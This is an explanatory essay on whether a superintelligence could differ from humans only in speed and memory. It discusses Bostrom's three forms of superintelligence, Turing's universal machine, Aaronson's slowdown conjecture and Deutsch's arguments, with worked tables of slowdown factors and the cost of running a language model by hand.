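# Is superintelligence only a matter of speed? Fast minds, better minds and the argument from Turing universality

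## What do speed, quality and universality mean here?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what its advantage over people would be. Some think it could only be speed and memory. They argue that a person with rules to follow, paper and enough time can carry out any computation, and so could do anything an AI could do, only more slowly. Others think a mind can be better in kind, with thoughts that people could not reach even with extra time. The dispute draws on a classification of superintelligences from recent philosophy and on the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s.

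### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is much better than the best human brains in almost every field, including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence and allows a sufficiently capable group to qualify.

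A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Five hours at that speed amounts to 50,000 hours of human thought, or nearly six years, which is enough time for a thesis. At a million times human speed, one working day equals about a thousand years of thought.

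A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any present group. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. This form may not differ in principle from the other two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, treats it as a way of being faster or doing better things, and usually an inferior one. For example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

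A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom admits that the notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. He gives the example of people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but think normally in most other respects. Recognising tunes therefore seems to need circuitry of its own. The example suggests that there may be other talents that every human being lacks, some of which might be very powerful, but it doesn't show that such talents exist or that nobody could work around the lack of them. A person with amusia could still compare two written melodies note by note. According to the universality argument, all human beings could work around missing talents in roughly this way.

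Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first building something else. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reaches are equal. Humanity's indirect reach is the same if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence. The three forms differ in direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to follow one another, and numbers help with work that divides into parts. Bostrom ranks quality as the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it might solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. Equal indirect reach is a weak kind of equality, because people who build a machine that solves a problem may not understand the solution they get.

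In a note to the same chapter, Bostrom grants that all three forms are, in a formal sense, equivalent to one another and to an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time. This notion of equivalence comes from Turing.

### Turing machines and universality

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to define exactly what a mechanical calculation is. He imagined a machine, now called a *Turing machine*, with a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal states. It operates only by following a table of rules, which specifies, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to print or erase, how to move along the tape, and which state to enter next.

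One of Turing's own examples has three rules and a single state, which he labelled b. The machine starts on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | blank | print 0 | b |
| b | 0 | move two squares right, print 1 | b |
| b | 1 | move two squares right, print 0 | b |

The first square is blank, so the first rule applies and the machine prints 0. The scanned square now holds a 0, so the machine follows the second rule, moving two squares to the right and printing 1. The third rule then moves it two more squares to the right, where it prints 0. The machine repeats these last two steps forever, printing 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Turing left every other square free for the rough notes that longer calculations need. He also gave a four-state version that prints the same digits without reading any of them, because its state alone determines the next digit.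 A machine can therefore keep track of its work either in its internal state or in marks on the tape, which will matter when a person takes the machine's place.

A table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code for this, which turns the four-state version into a 47-digit number. He then designed one fixed machine, the *universal Turing machine*, that starts with the coded table of any other machine on its tape and prints the same sequence the other machine would print. It writes out the other machine's current situation (the tape, the scanned square and the state), looks up the rule that applies, writes out the resulting situation, and repeats. Everyday computers follow the same principle, in that the hardware stays the same while the programs change.

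Here, one machine *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, though it may need many more steps and much more memory. Turing's universal machine takes many steps, searching the table and copying symbols, for each step of the machine it simulates. It also writes out that machine's whole situation after each step. If the simulated machine takes up one new square per step, the situations written out over 1,000 steps cover about 500,000 squares (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 1,000), even before the code lengthens them.

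More efficient designs exist, and for many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that computer scientists sort problems by how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. Growth like *n*² counts as efficient and growth like 2ⁿ as inefficient, and a problem stays on the same side of that line for almost any reasonable choice of machine. Quantum computers may be an exception. But even when a problem is on the same side for two machines, they can differ enormously in how long they take to solve it, and the fact that one can simulate the other doesn't limit the difference.

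The *Church–Turing thesis*, named partly after the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a procedure: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so takes "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Nobody can prove the thesis the way one proves a theorem, because the everyday idea of a procedure has no mathematical definition. Turing conceded that arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition, but he also offered other support, including an outline proof that Church's quite different definition picks out the same class of calculations.

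Some well-defined tasks are outside the class. Turing proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and always determine whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. More speed would not help, so a superintelligence running on a computer has the same limit as everyone else.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns procedures that a clerk could follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it, and one mistake is to read it as a discovery about brains. It is a further assumption that a mind does nothing except compute. This is fairly safe to assume for an AI program on a digital computer, because the program is a set of exact instructions. It is open to dispute for human minds, and any argument that treats people and machines as computers of the same kind depends on the assumption.

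### A person with paper, and a person without

When Turing wrote "computer", he often meant a person calculating on paper, and he modelled his machine on one. Such a person can take in only a few symbols at a time. For example, people have to count the digits in a row of nines to tell whether there are fifteen or sixteen. Turing also assumed that only finitely many distinct states of mind matter to the work, and that a person who needs more can write more down instead. In his extreme case, a worker does one step per sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, so the worker can forget everything between sittings.

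These observations support the claim that a machine can do whatever the clerk does. The universality argument needs the converse, that the clerk can do whatever a machine does, which is easier to accept. Anyone who can follow the three-line table above can follow a longer one, including the universal machine's. So someone with the rules, a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time, who corrects every mistake, can run any program. If a superintelligent AI is a program, that person can run it too.

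The paper is essential. Turing's second example is a machine that prints 001011011101111 and so on, where each run of 1s is one longer than the run before. Suppose a device with *N* possible internal states has to produce this sequence with no tape and no other input. If each state fixes the next, the device must return to an earlier state within *N* steps, and from then on it repeats itself. The sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, so the device will eventually go wrong, however large *N* is. A bare brain also has finite memory, so someone reciting the sequence unaided would sooner or later lose count of the 1s. Strictly speaking, then, a person is universal only with an unlimited supply of paper.

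Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult stores about a billion bits, roughly 125 megabytes. Assuming one bit for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells) gives an upper limit about a million times higher. The gap shows how uncertain such estimates are, but the argument does not depend on which is closer to the truth. Physical computers also have finite memories, and a laptop counts as universal only because its owner can keep adding storage. Finite memory therefore does not make people different in kind from machines. The difference in degree may still be very large, because a person can hold only about four or five items in mind at once and has to read everything else from the page.

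### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Someone can run a program without understanding what it does. A clerk might follow the three-rule table for a year and never notice that the digits alternate. Following the rules in this way is *executing* a program, and it is the only ability the clerk needs in Turing's account.

*Checking* a result means finding out whether a proposed answer is correct. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a single multiplication can confirm it. *Discovering* the answer takes more work. Someone given only the number 8,051 who tries dividing it by each prime in order will find a factor on the twenty-third division. As numbers get longer, the work of factoring them by known methods grows faster than the work of multiplying the factors together. Aaronson says that if discovering answers were always as easy as checking them, anyone able to appreciate a great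 symphony could compose one. Almost all specialists believe that discovering is harder than checking for many important problems, though nobody has proved it.

*Understanding* is the hardest of the four to define, and there is no agreed test for it, but some signs of it are clear in a small case. Someone who understands the three-rule machine can say that its millionth digit is a 1 without running it that far, explain why the pattern never breaks, and work out how to change the rules so that it prints 001001 instead.

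Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. A referee can verify each line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. People sometimes find a remedy that works and cannot explain why. Most students who understand calculus would never have invented it. Turing's result implies that a person with enough paper and time could execute any program, and could check an answer wherever a definite procedure for checking exists. The person could also make discoveries, in a sense, by running a program that searches for an answer, or even the program of a machine that had found one. But the result does not show that the person would understand what was on the paper, or could have thought of it without the program.

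The gap between us and a superintelligence may be like the gap between a slow computer and a fast one, where the slow machine eventually gets the same answers. Or it may be like the gap between a dog and a person, where giving the dog more time might make no difference.

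## Why would universal computation make superintelligence a matter of speed?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, both think the slow computer is the better comparison. They start from Turing's universal machine and reach similar conclusions about what people could understand. But their arguments differ, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

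### Aaronson's ceiling

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and leave biology behind. Most of the post is about timing, and Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries, perhaps millennia. But he agreed that superintelligent machines were compatible with all known laws of physics. Apart from the timing, the one idea he had real trouble with was that such beings would be no more comprehensible to people than people are to dogs.

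His reason is an analogy with the theory of computation. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, like the device that eventually loses count of its 1s. Extra time does not help it. Adding a tape turns it into a Turing machine, which never loses count, so the two differ in kind. Someone who knew only these two sorts of machine might well expect a third, as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata.

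Aaronson points out that, for computing machines, we know this intuition is mistaken. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how long they take. Theorists can define stronger machines, such as one with a device that gives the answers to problems Turing proved unsolvable, but nobody knows how to build one. If minds are like machines in this respect, they have a ceiling too, and humans may already have reached it.

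An AI that differed from us only in speed could still be very impressive. Aaronson imagines a human who thinks at ten thousand times our rate. Following one day of that person's thoughts at an ordinary pace would take about 27 years. He concludes that people might eventually have to play history "in extreme slow motion" to understand it, but that understanding it would never become impossible.

Aaronson's later post *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* helps explain why he finds this so persuasive. In it, he recalls learning the programming language BASIC at eleven. He thought it obvious that a grown-up language such as C would let him write programs that were impossible in BASIC, and he dreamed of inventing a language so powerful that it would be the key to artificial intelligence. Then he learned that no such language could exist. A LISP program, for instance, can take another program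 as input and modify it, which BASIC has no direct way to do. But someone can write a LISP interpreter in BASIC, a program that reads LISP instructions and carries them out, and then run any LISP program on it.

A childhood friend of his found a cruder workaround. Not knowing that BASIC could store lists, he packed each list into the prime factors of a single number. For example, 48,600 equals 2³ × 3⁵ × 5², so it can stand for the list 3, 5, 2. To read the second entry, the program counts how many times 3 divides the number. Repeating such divisions for every lookup is extremely slow, but the program gets the same answers as one with proper lists, as long as the numbers fit in memory. A person trying to follow a superintelligence would be in roughly this position, making up for missing equipment with a great deal of extra work.

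### The slowdown conjecture

Aaronson later made the claim more precise. He conjectured that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is a constant *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He called this a strong guess based essentially on the Church–Turing thesis, and said Deutsch had argued for the same view. He also allowed that *k* could be something like 10²⁰, which makes it unclear how much it would mean to say that a human "could understand" the AI.

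The conjecture's origin is a little uncertain. A quotation from 2013 dates it to about a year earlier. The most likely source is the discussion under Aaronson's blog post *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, which is about whether an AI without empathy would be a psychopath and is listed under 25 May in his *Archive for May, 2012*.

In the conjecture, *k* can depend on the AI. A more powerful AI may need a larger *k*, and no single value has to work for all of them. The conjecture therefore sets no limit on how far ahead of people an AI could be. It excludes only an AI that people could not understand at any speed.

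It is also a claim about understanding. A claim only about simulation would be easy to prove for any AI that runs as a program and never uses more than a fixed amount of memory. Suppose the memory holds *M* symbols. A person who has all of them on paper can carry out one step of the program by finding the relevant symbols, applying the rule and writing down the result. At worst, the person has to look through every symbol, so the work per step is at most a fixed multiple of *M*. Dividing the longest time the person could need for a step by the time the AI needs gives a value of *k* that is always large enough. (If the AI could add memory forever, the search would take longer and longer, and no fixed *k* would be enough.) This proof also works for a person who has no idea what the symbols mean, so it does not establish the claim about understanding.

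### Deutsch on hardware

Deutsch set out his position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and discussed it again in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He splits the question of whether an AI could be fundamentally more intelligent than people into a hardware question and a software question.

On hardware, Deutsch says that the brain is already a universal computer, able to run any program within limits of speed and memory. He acknowledges these limits. He and Patel will presumably both be dead in a hundred years, and nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. But people can add speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, Deutsch argues, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast.

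Aaronson imagines slowing the AI down until a person can keep up, while Deutsch imagines speeding up the person. Patel doubted that brains would be so easy to expand, and that doubt seems fair for any foreseeable technology. Owning a fast computer does not make people think faster, because they still have to take in its output through the same eyes and small working memory. Deutsch's argument requires a technology that speeds up thinking itself. Known physics does not seem to rule this out, but people would have to have the technology by the time they needed it.

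The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In his book, Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, then computers can supply what is missing, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it means something that no machine could make up for, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, and Deutsch thinks this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He says that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld the Greeks used to explain winter.

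Deutsch also discussed with Patel a possibility that falls between the two halves of the dilemma, that an alien or an AI might have hardware that people lack, adapted to certain concepts. He asked us to imagine someone born without whatever part of the brain is responsible for love, or for mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and if it got them right, the device would be indistinguishable from the natural part. The person could then feel love, or follow the mathematics.

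Deutsch's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a particular piece of tissue has powers no computer could copy. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who used the example of people who cannot recognise tunes to suggest that the whole human species might lack some talents. In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch has shown that people and superintelligences might have the same indirect reach, which Bostrom had already accepted. Their direct reach would still differ for as long as people lacked the implants they needed to grasp some concepts.

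The charge of supernaturalism seems weaker still. Deutsch infers "this has no explanation" from "no human could explain this", but a fact might have a good explanation with too many interlocking parts for any person to keep track of. Larger minds could test that explanation by experiment and use it to build things that worked. Elsewhere in the book, Deutsch objects to the Persephone myth because a storyteller could have swapped in another goddess with another motive and explained winter equally well. An explanation that is merely too big for us would not have that fault.

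Still, Deutsch fairly asks people who agree with Rees what would put an explanation beyond human understanding. Anything an AI could write down is a finite string of symbols. People can break it into parts, name the parts, study them separately and pass on what they learn to the next generation, which is how they came to understand quantum theory. Rees does not identify any feature of an explanation that would prevent this. He relies on the comparison with the chimpanzee, which assumes that people have not crossed some threshold that chimpanzees have yet to reach.

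### Deutsch on software

Universal hardware does not create explanations by itself, so Deutsch also argues that human minds run a kind of program that makes them universal explainers, able to create any explanation that can be created. He guesses that every true AI would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person with the same range as us. In the book he admits that there could be intermediate levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes there are none.

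Deutsch thinks that, brain damage aside, when one person can understand something that another cannot, the difference is nearly always in their software. He told Patel about the writer Brett Hall, who has often said that he would like to speak Mandarin but will probably never want to enough to learn it, though nothing about his hardware prevents him. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate to an unfamiliar country, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Someone from a culture without modern physics and logic would have to learn much more than new vocabulary to understand quantum computing, but could do it. So people may never understand something they are capable of understanding, and explaining it more slowly would not necessarily help.

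### The argument in six steps

Neither author sets the argument out in numbered premises. Put together from what they say, the version that relies most directly on Turing goes like this:

1. Minds compute. For everything that a human or artificial mind does, there is a program that does the same.
2. Any universal machine can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.
3. A human with unlimited paper and time is a universal machine.
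4. So a human with unlimited paper and time can simulate any AI.
5. Whoever can simulate a mind can come to understand whatever that mind understands.
6. So an AI can differ from a human only in speed and memory.

The claim that universal machines can simulate one another is a theorem, and it is the most secure part of the argument. But the theorem is about Turing machines and their equivalents, and writers often stretch it. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) quotes Jack Copeland's warning about the "myth" that Turing proved his universal machine could simulate any machine whatsoever. Turing did not prove this, because he was not writing about everything a physical device might do.

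The argument needs a broader claim to cover every AI that could physically exist. Aaronson's *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the traditional version, anyone who thinks hard enough will realise that Turing machines are what they meant by computation all along. The physical version is that Turing machines capture whatever the physical universe allows anyone to compute. Someone could refute this version by building a device that computes something a Turing machine can't, but nobody has. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although the known methods can take exponentially longer, so quantum computers are not a counterexample.

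The claim that minds compute is also empirical. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that human minds do. He argues from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof that mathematicians can see truths that no program would let them prove, a case Aaronson took up in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 10.5*. Physicists also may not yet know whether their theories are computable, which is another reason for caution. A reader's comment in Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized Open Thread* quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote that, as far as he knew, this was still an open problem for general relativity and the standard model of particle physics.

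If Penrose is right, people can do something that programs can't. A person with paper could still simulate anything done by an AI that was an ordinary program, so the part of the argument that matters most here would survive. Speed and memory would no longer be the only differences between people and the AI, but the further difference would be in our favour. The argument would be weaker if an AI used uncomputable physics and people did not.

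The premise that a human with paper is a universal computer idealises people, who make mistakes and run out of time and paper. Calling a laptop universal is a similar idealisation. If we accept the idealisation about people, the conclusion that a human can simulate any AI follows.

### From simulating to understanding

Unlike the argument's other steps, the step from simulating a mind to understanding it has been neither proved mathematically nor established empirically. Turing's results are about which outputs a machine can produce, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of understanding. Nobody has slowed down a superintelligence and watched a person try to follow it. The conclusion depends entirely on this step, because without it the argument shows only that a person could copy out an AI's work.

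Some computer scientists objected to a similar leap in the discussion under Aaronson's toaster post. Vijay D'Silva had met experienced researchers who regarded every way of structuring a computation as an abstraction of Turing machines. He disagreed because they considered only the result of a computation and ignored its structure. Aaronson claimed that all reasonable programming languages have the same expressive power, meaning that they can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Noam Zeilberger compared this to claiming that all human languages are equal in expressive power, which linguists and philosophers have long debated and nobody would settle by citing Turing. Aaronson replied that the sense in which programming languages are equal is by far the more surprising and important one. That may well be right for programming languages, but it is less clear for minds, because understanding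 a piece of reasoning seems to have a lot to do with its structure, and someone can have all the right outputs without that understanding.

The step has some plausibility, though, because a person who simulates an AI on paper can see everything that happens inside it. Unlike Turing's clerk, an inquisitive person could stop at any point, look at the intermediate results, change an input and run the same stretch again to see what differs. They could name recurring patterns and use those names in place of thousands of steps. People do learn about complicated systems this way. But the method works only if the system has patterns small enough for a person to hold in mind, and Turing's theorem does not guarantee that every system does.

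A complexity theorist who posts online as lazygraduatestudent is more open than most about making this step by analogy. In an exchange with the essayist Gwern, he or she suggested that "by analogy" all sufficiently smart agents might be able to understand each other, though some might need far longer, for example a million times as long. Gwern objected that a human with 80 billion neurons could hardly simulate an AI with 160 billion. The theorist replied that pencil and paper would make up the difference, at least in theory. That answers the objection about simulation, but writing symbols down is not obviously a substitute for the extra neurons in understanding what the symbols mean. The theorist did not claim to have proof, and the only further evidence he or she offered was that a decent mathematics student seems able to understand any known proof with enough work.

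Aaronson and Deutsch differ at this step. Aaronson moves from computing to understanding more or less directly, since his conjecture is about understanding and he supports it essentially with the Church–Turing thesis. Deutsch treats computing and explaining as different abilities. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees is running a program more sophisticated than anything in robotics, and that telling a scary story around a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming. Yet the wolf cannot tell a story, and storytelling is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. For Deutsch, the brain's universality as a computer removes the hardware obstacles, but the claim that people can explain everything explicable needs a separate argument.

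So his argument does not depend on the premise that simulating leads to understanding, and the objection that a clerk may understand nothing does not apply to it. It does need the premise that humans are universal explainers, which is no easier to establish. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had first defined exactly what a machine was. There is no comparable definition of an explanation, so nobody can yet prove that a given being can create every explanation. The success of science is some evidence that humans can, but science records only the explanations people have found, and any that were permanently beyond them would be missing from it.

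The two also mean different things when they deny that an AI could be beyond us. Deutsch told Patel that AIs and humans have the same range of thought, and he treats any advantage in speed or memory as a hardware difference that people can overcome. Aaronson has been more willing to call such an advantage intelligence. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said he saw no reason to believe that the human brain has reached the physical limit of intelligence, since it has been held back by mundane constraints such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal. This is compatible with his conjecture, which limits how incomprehensible an AI could be but not how capable. His *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* likewise treats it as an empirical question whether AI will surpass people at every task and take over civilisation from them.

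## At what slowdown does being able to follow in principle stop mattering?

Aaronson allowed that *k*, the factor by which someone would have to slow an AI down, could be something like 10²⁰. To follow one of the AI's thoughts, a person would need *k* times as long as the AI took to have it.

| *k* | One second of AI thought | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 27 years |
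| 350,000 | 4 days | 40 years | 960 years |
| 10⁶ | 11.6 days | 114 years | 2,700 years |
| 10⁹ | 32 years | 114,000 years | 2.7 million years |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 trillion years | 11 quadrillion years | 270 quadrillion years |

At *k* = 10²⁰, one second of AI thought takes about 230 times the age of the universe to follow. The table's figures are for a reader who never sleeps. Such a reader would need forty years to follow an hour of AI thought at *k* = 350,000, but for someone working ordinary hours, an hour takes a whole career of 80,000 working hours at only *k* = 80,000.

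Speed alone could produce some of these values. If a mind thinks exactly as people do but *s* times faster, a person could follow it once it was slowed down by a factor of *s*, so *k* equals *s*. According to If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and possibly millions or billions of times faster. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster, according to Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence 5*. Fast components don't guarantee an equally fast mind, but they make the middle rows of the table conceivable. A *k* of 10²⁰ is 100 billion times larger than a billion, so something besides speed would have to explain it. Each of the AI's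 thoughts would have to take a person an enormous amount of work to unpack.

### How long is too long?

The threshold is lowest for a person who has to approve an AI's decisions. If the AI thinks for a minute and the overseer has a day to respond, *k* cannot exceed 1,440. If the AI never stops thinking, one overseer can't keep up even at a *k* of 10, because each day of the AI's work takes ten days to follow.

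Someone who only wants to understand a past episode can spend a lifetime on it. Forty years of unbroken study would cover one second of AI thought at *k* = 1.3 billion, one hour at *k* = 350,000, or one year at *k* = 40.

A civilisation can pass the work from one generation to the next. Scholars who started when writing began, about 5,000 years ago, would by now have finished following an hour of AI thought at a slowdown of *k* = 44 million, or a second at *k* = 160 billion. Beyond that, no person or civilisation able to follow the thought to its end is likely to exist.

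The complexity theorist lazygraduatestudent suggested a slowdown of a million. Gwern objected that a model running a million times too slowly is not very helpful, especially to someone trying to control the thing it models. The theorist agreed that following an AI at such a slowdown was "not too interesting", but still thought it better to picture an AI as a very fast human than as a god. This picture helps with questions such as whether an AI could deduce the laws of physics from a single video frame. That seems a fair defence, and it makes the conjecture useful even when *k* is far too large for oversight.

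Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is more critical of arguments that assume unlimited time. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, though the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant, and no such ant has ever existed or ever will.

### Sharing the work

If eight billion people divided the work perfectly and did nothing else, they would need about 400 years to follow one second of AI thought at *k* = 10²⁰.

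Most work does not divide so well, and *Superintelligence 5* adds that the people doing the parts have to communicate, which adds work. Even if only 1% of the steps have to be done in sequence, no crowd can finish in less than 1% of the time one person would need. At *k* = 10⁶, the crowd would still need more than a year to work through an hour of AI thought.

Checking a finished calculation is easier to divide among many people than doing a new one. If the AI has saved all its intermediate results, one person can check the millionth step without waiting for anyone to redo the first 999,999. Mathematicians can divide up a long proof in the same way, with each checking one part and assuming the others are correct. The crowd may then know that every step is correct even though no one in it understands the whole.

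More people may not bring much more understanding either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists to count significant advances in science and technology, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Only the first problem would slow down a crowd of people reading an AI's work, since the AI would already have made the discoveries. The count was unpublished, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

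### A language model by hand

Simulating an AI takes much more work than reading what it writes. Suppose a language model uses 49 billion active parameters, or stored numbers, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 10¹¹ operations. A person doing one operation a second, without a break, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token.

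One operation a second is generous, because the multiplications often involve several digits. At one a minute, a token takes about 186,000 years. The active parameters alone, printed 500 to a page, would fill almost 200,000 volumes of 500 pages each. The clerk would also make mistakes. If one operation in twenty went wrong, independently of the others, doing every operation 31 times and keeping the majority answer would give the clerk about a 98% chance of completing a token without an error. Even at one operation a second, this would take nearly 100,000 years.

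A model does about as much work per token on a hard question as on an easy one. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* explains that a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a very large but constant amount of work each time it runs. (Strictly, the work grows somewhat with the length of the text so far.) To do more work on a question, the model has to produce more tokens. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the clerk needs 31 million years.

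A crowd would help a great deal here. Eight billion people sharing the operations perfectly would need only 12 seconds per token. But each layer of the network depends on the results of the one before. If there are a hundred layers, and people need an hour to collect and redistribute the results of each, a token takes about four days and the 10,000 tokens take 114 years.

If the model produces 50 tokens a second, *k* is about 5 × 10¹² for a clerk doing one operation a second and about 9 for someone who just reads the text at 250 words a minute. Aaronson's conjecture is about understanding the AI, which might involve a slowdown between these two figures. Understanding it could also take longer than one full simulation, if a person had to rerun the model many times with different inputs to find out what its parts do.

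### When a summary will do

A short explanation can save almost all the work of a simulation. Aaronson gives the example of placing 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes so that no two share a hole, which is obviously impossible. When people translated the problem into logical symbols and gave it to the puzzle-solving programs of the time, the programs tried arrangement after arrangement, in a number of steps that grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. Nobody could simulate such a search to the end, but anyone who notices that there are more pigeons than holes knows that it would find no solution.

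Proofs save work in a similar way, because they leave out the failed attempts. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. As Aaronson explains, a computer could try every string of that length, but even with a two-symbol alphabet there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, or about 10³⁰¹. Checking one proposed proof of that length only requires going through it line by line. If an AI found a proof after trillions of steps, mathematicians would need to follow only the proof, not the search.

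A short summary may not exist, though. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ possible descriptions of at most 980 digits. So fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 digits shorter than the string itself. An AI's knowledge of the world isn't random, so people could presumably compress much of it, but the result might still be too large for a person to grasp. If the AI's verdict depends on a million weak clues, a summary of the ten strongest might support the wrong verdict.

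A short description may also be of little use. Aaronson compares the largest prime known in 2011, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, with "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". Both descriptions are short, and each picks out exactly one number. We have a fast method for working out the digits of the first, which would fill about 30,000 pages. We have no comparably fast method that is sure to find the second, and Aaronson suggests that this is why only the first seems to be a "known" prime. An AI's program is likewise a complete description of what the AI will do with a given input, and it may be far shorter than a record of every step, but sometimes the only known way to find out what the AI will do is to run the program.

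### Is *k* a constant?

So far *k* has been one fixed number for each AI, but the gap between two minds may depend on the problem. The engineer Bowyer (2017) argued that people should ask about the computational complexity of general intelligence before getting carried away by talk of superintelligence. If the complexity is linear, a computer ten times bigger or faster is ten times smarter. At the other extreme, it is exponential, and each further step in intelligence multiplies the computing power required.

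The same contrast applies to methods of solving a problem. Suppose a person and an AI do the same number of steps per second, but the person knows only a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, while the AI knows one that takes *n*³.

| *n* | Person's steps (2ⁿ) | AI's steps (*n*³) | Speed-up the person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| 20 | 1 million | 8,000 | 130 |
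| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 125,000 | 9 billion |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 1 million | 10²⁴ |

A better algorithm acts like a speed-up that grows with the size of the problem. On the smallest problem, neither the person nor the AI has an advantage, but at *n* = 100 the person would need a speed-up of about 10²⁴ to keep pace. Making the person a million times faster would add only 20 to the largest *n* they could manage in a given time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The same increase in speed would let the AI handle problems a hundred times as large.

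This does not refute the slowdown conjecture. A person who simulates the AI also gets to use its *n*³ method, and the cost falls back to whatever each of the AI's steps costs by hand. The growing gap is between someone who has the method and someone who doesn't. (Whether an ordinary mind could eventually find the method unaided is a separate question.)

In some cases the work of simulation may itself grow exponentially. To simulate *n* quantum bits on paper by the most direct general method, a person must track 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 quantum bits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The best *k* for an AI that relied on a quantum computer might still be a constant, because any one machine has a fixed number of quantum bits.

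A constant can still be too large to be practical. Aaronson raises this difficulty for his own field, using chess. Theorists have proved that the work of playing perfectly on an *n* × *n* board grows exponentially with *n*. On the standard 8 × 8 board it takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is a constant, so strictly speaking its size, rather than the theorems about growth, explains why people who know the rules cannot play perfectly.

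### Is quality just great speed at some problems?

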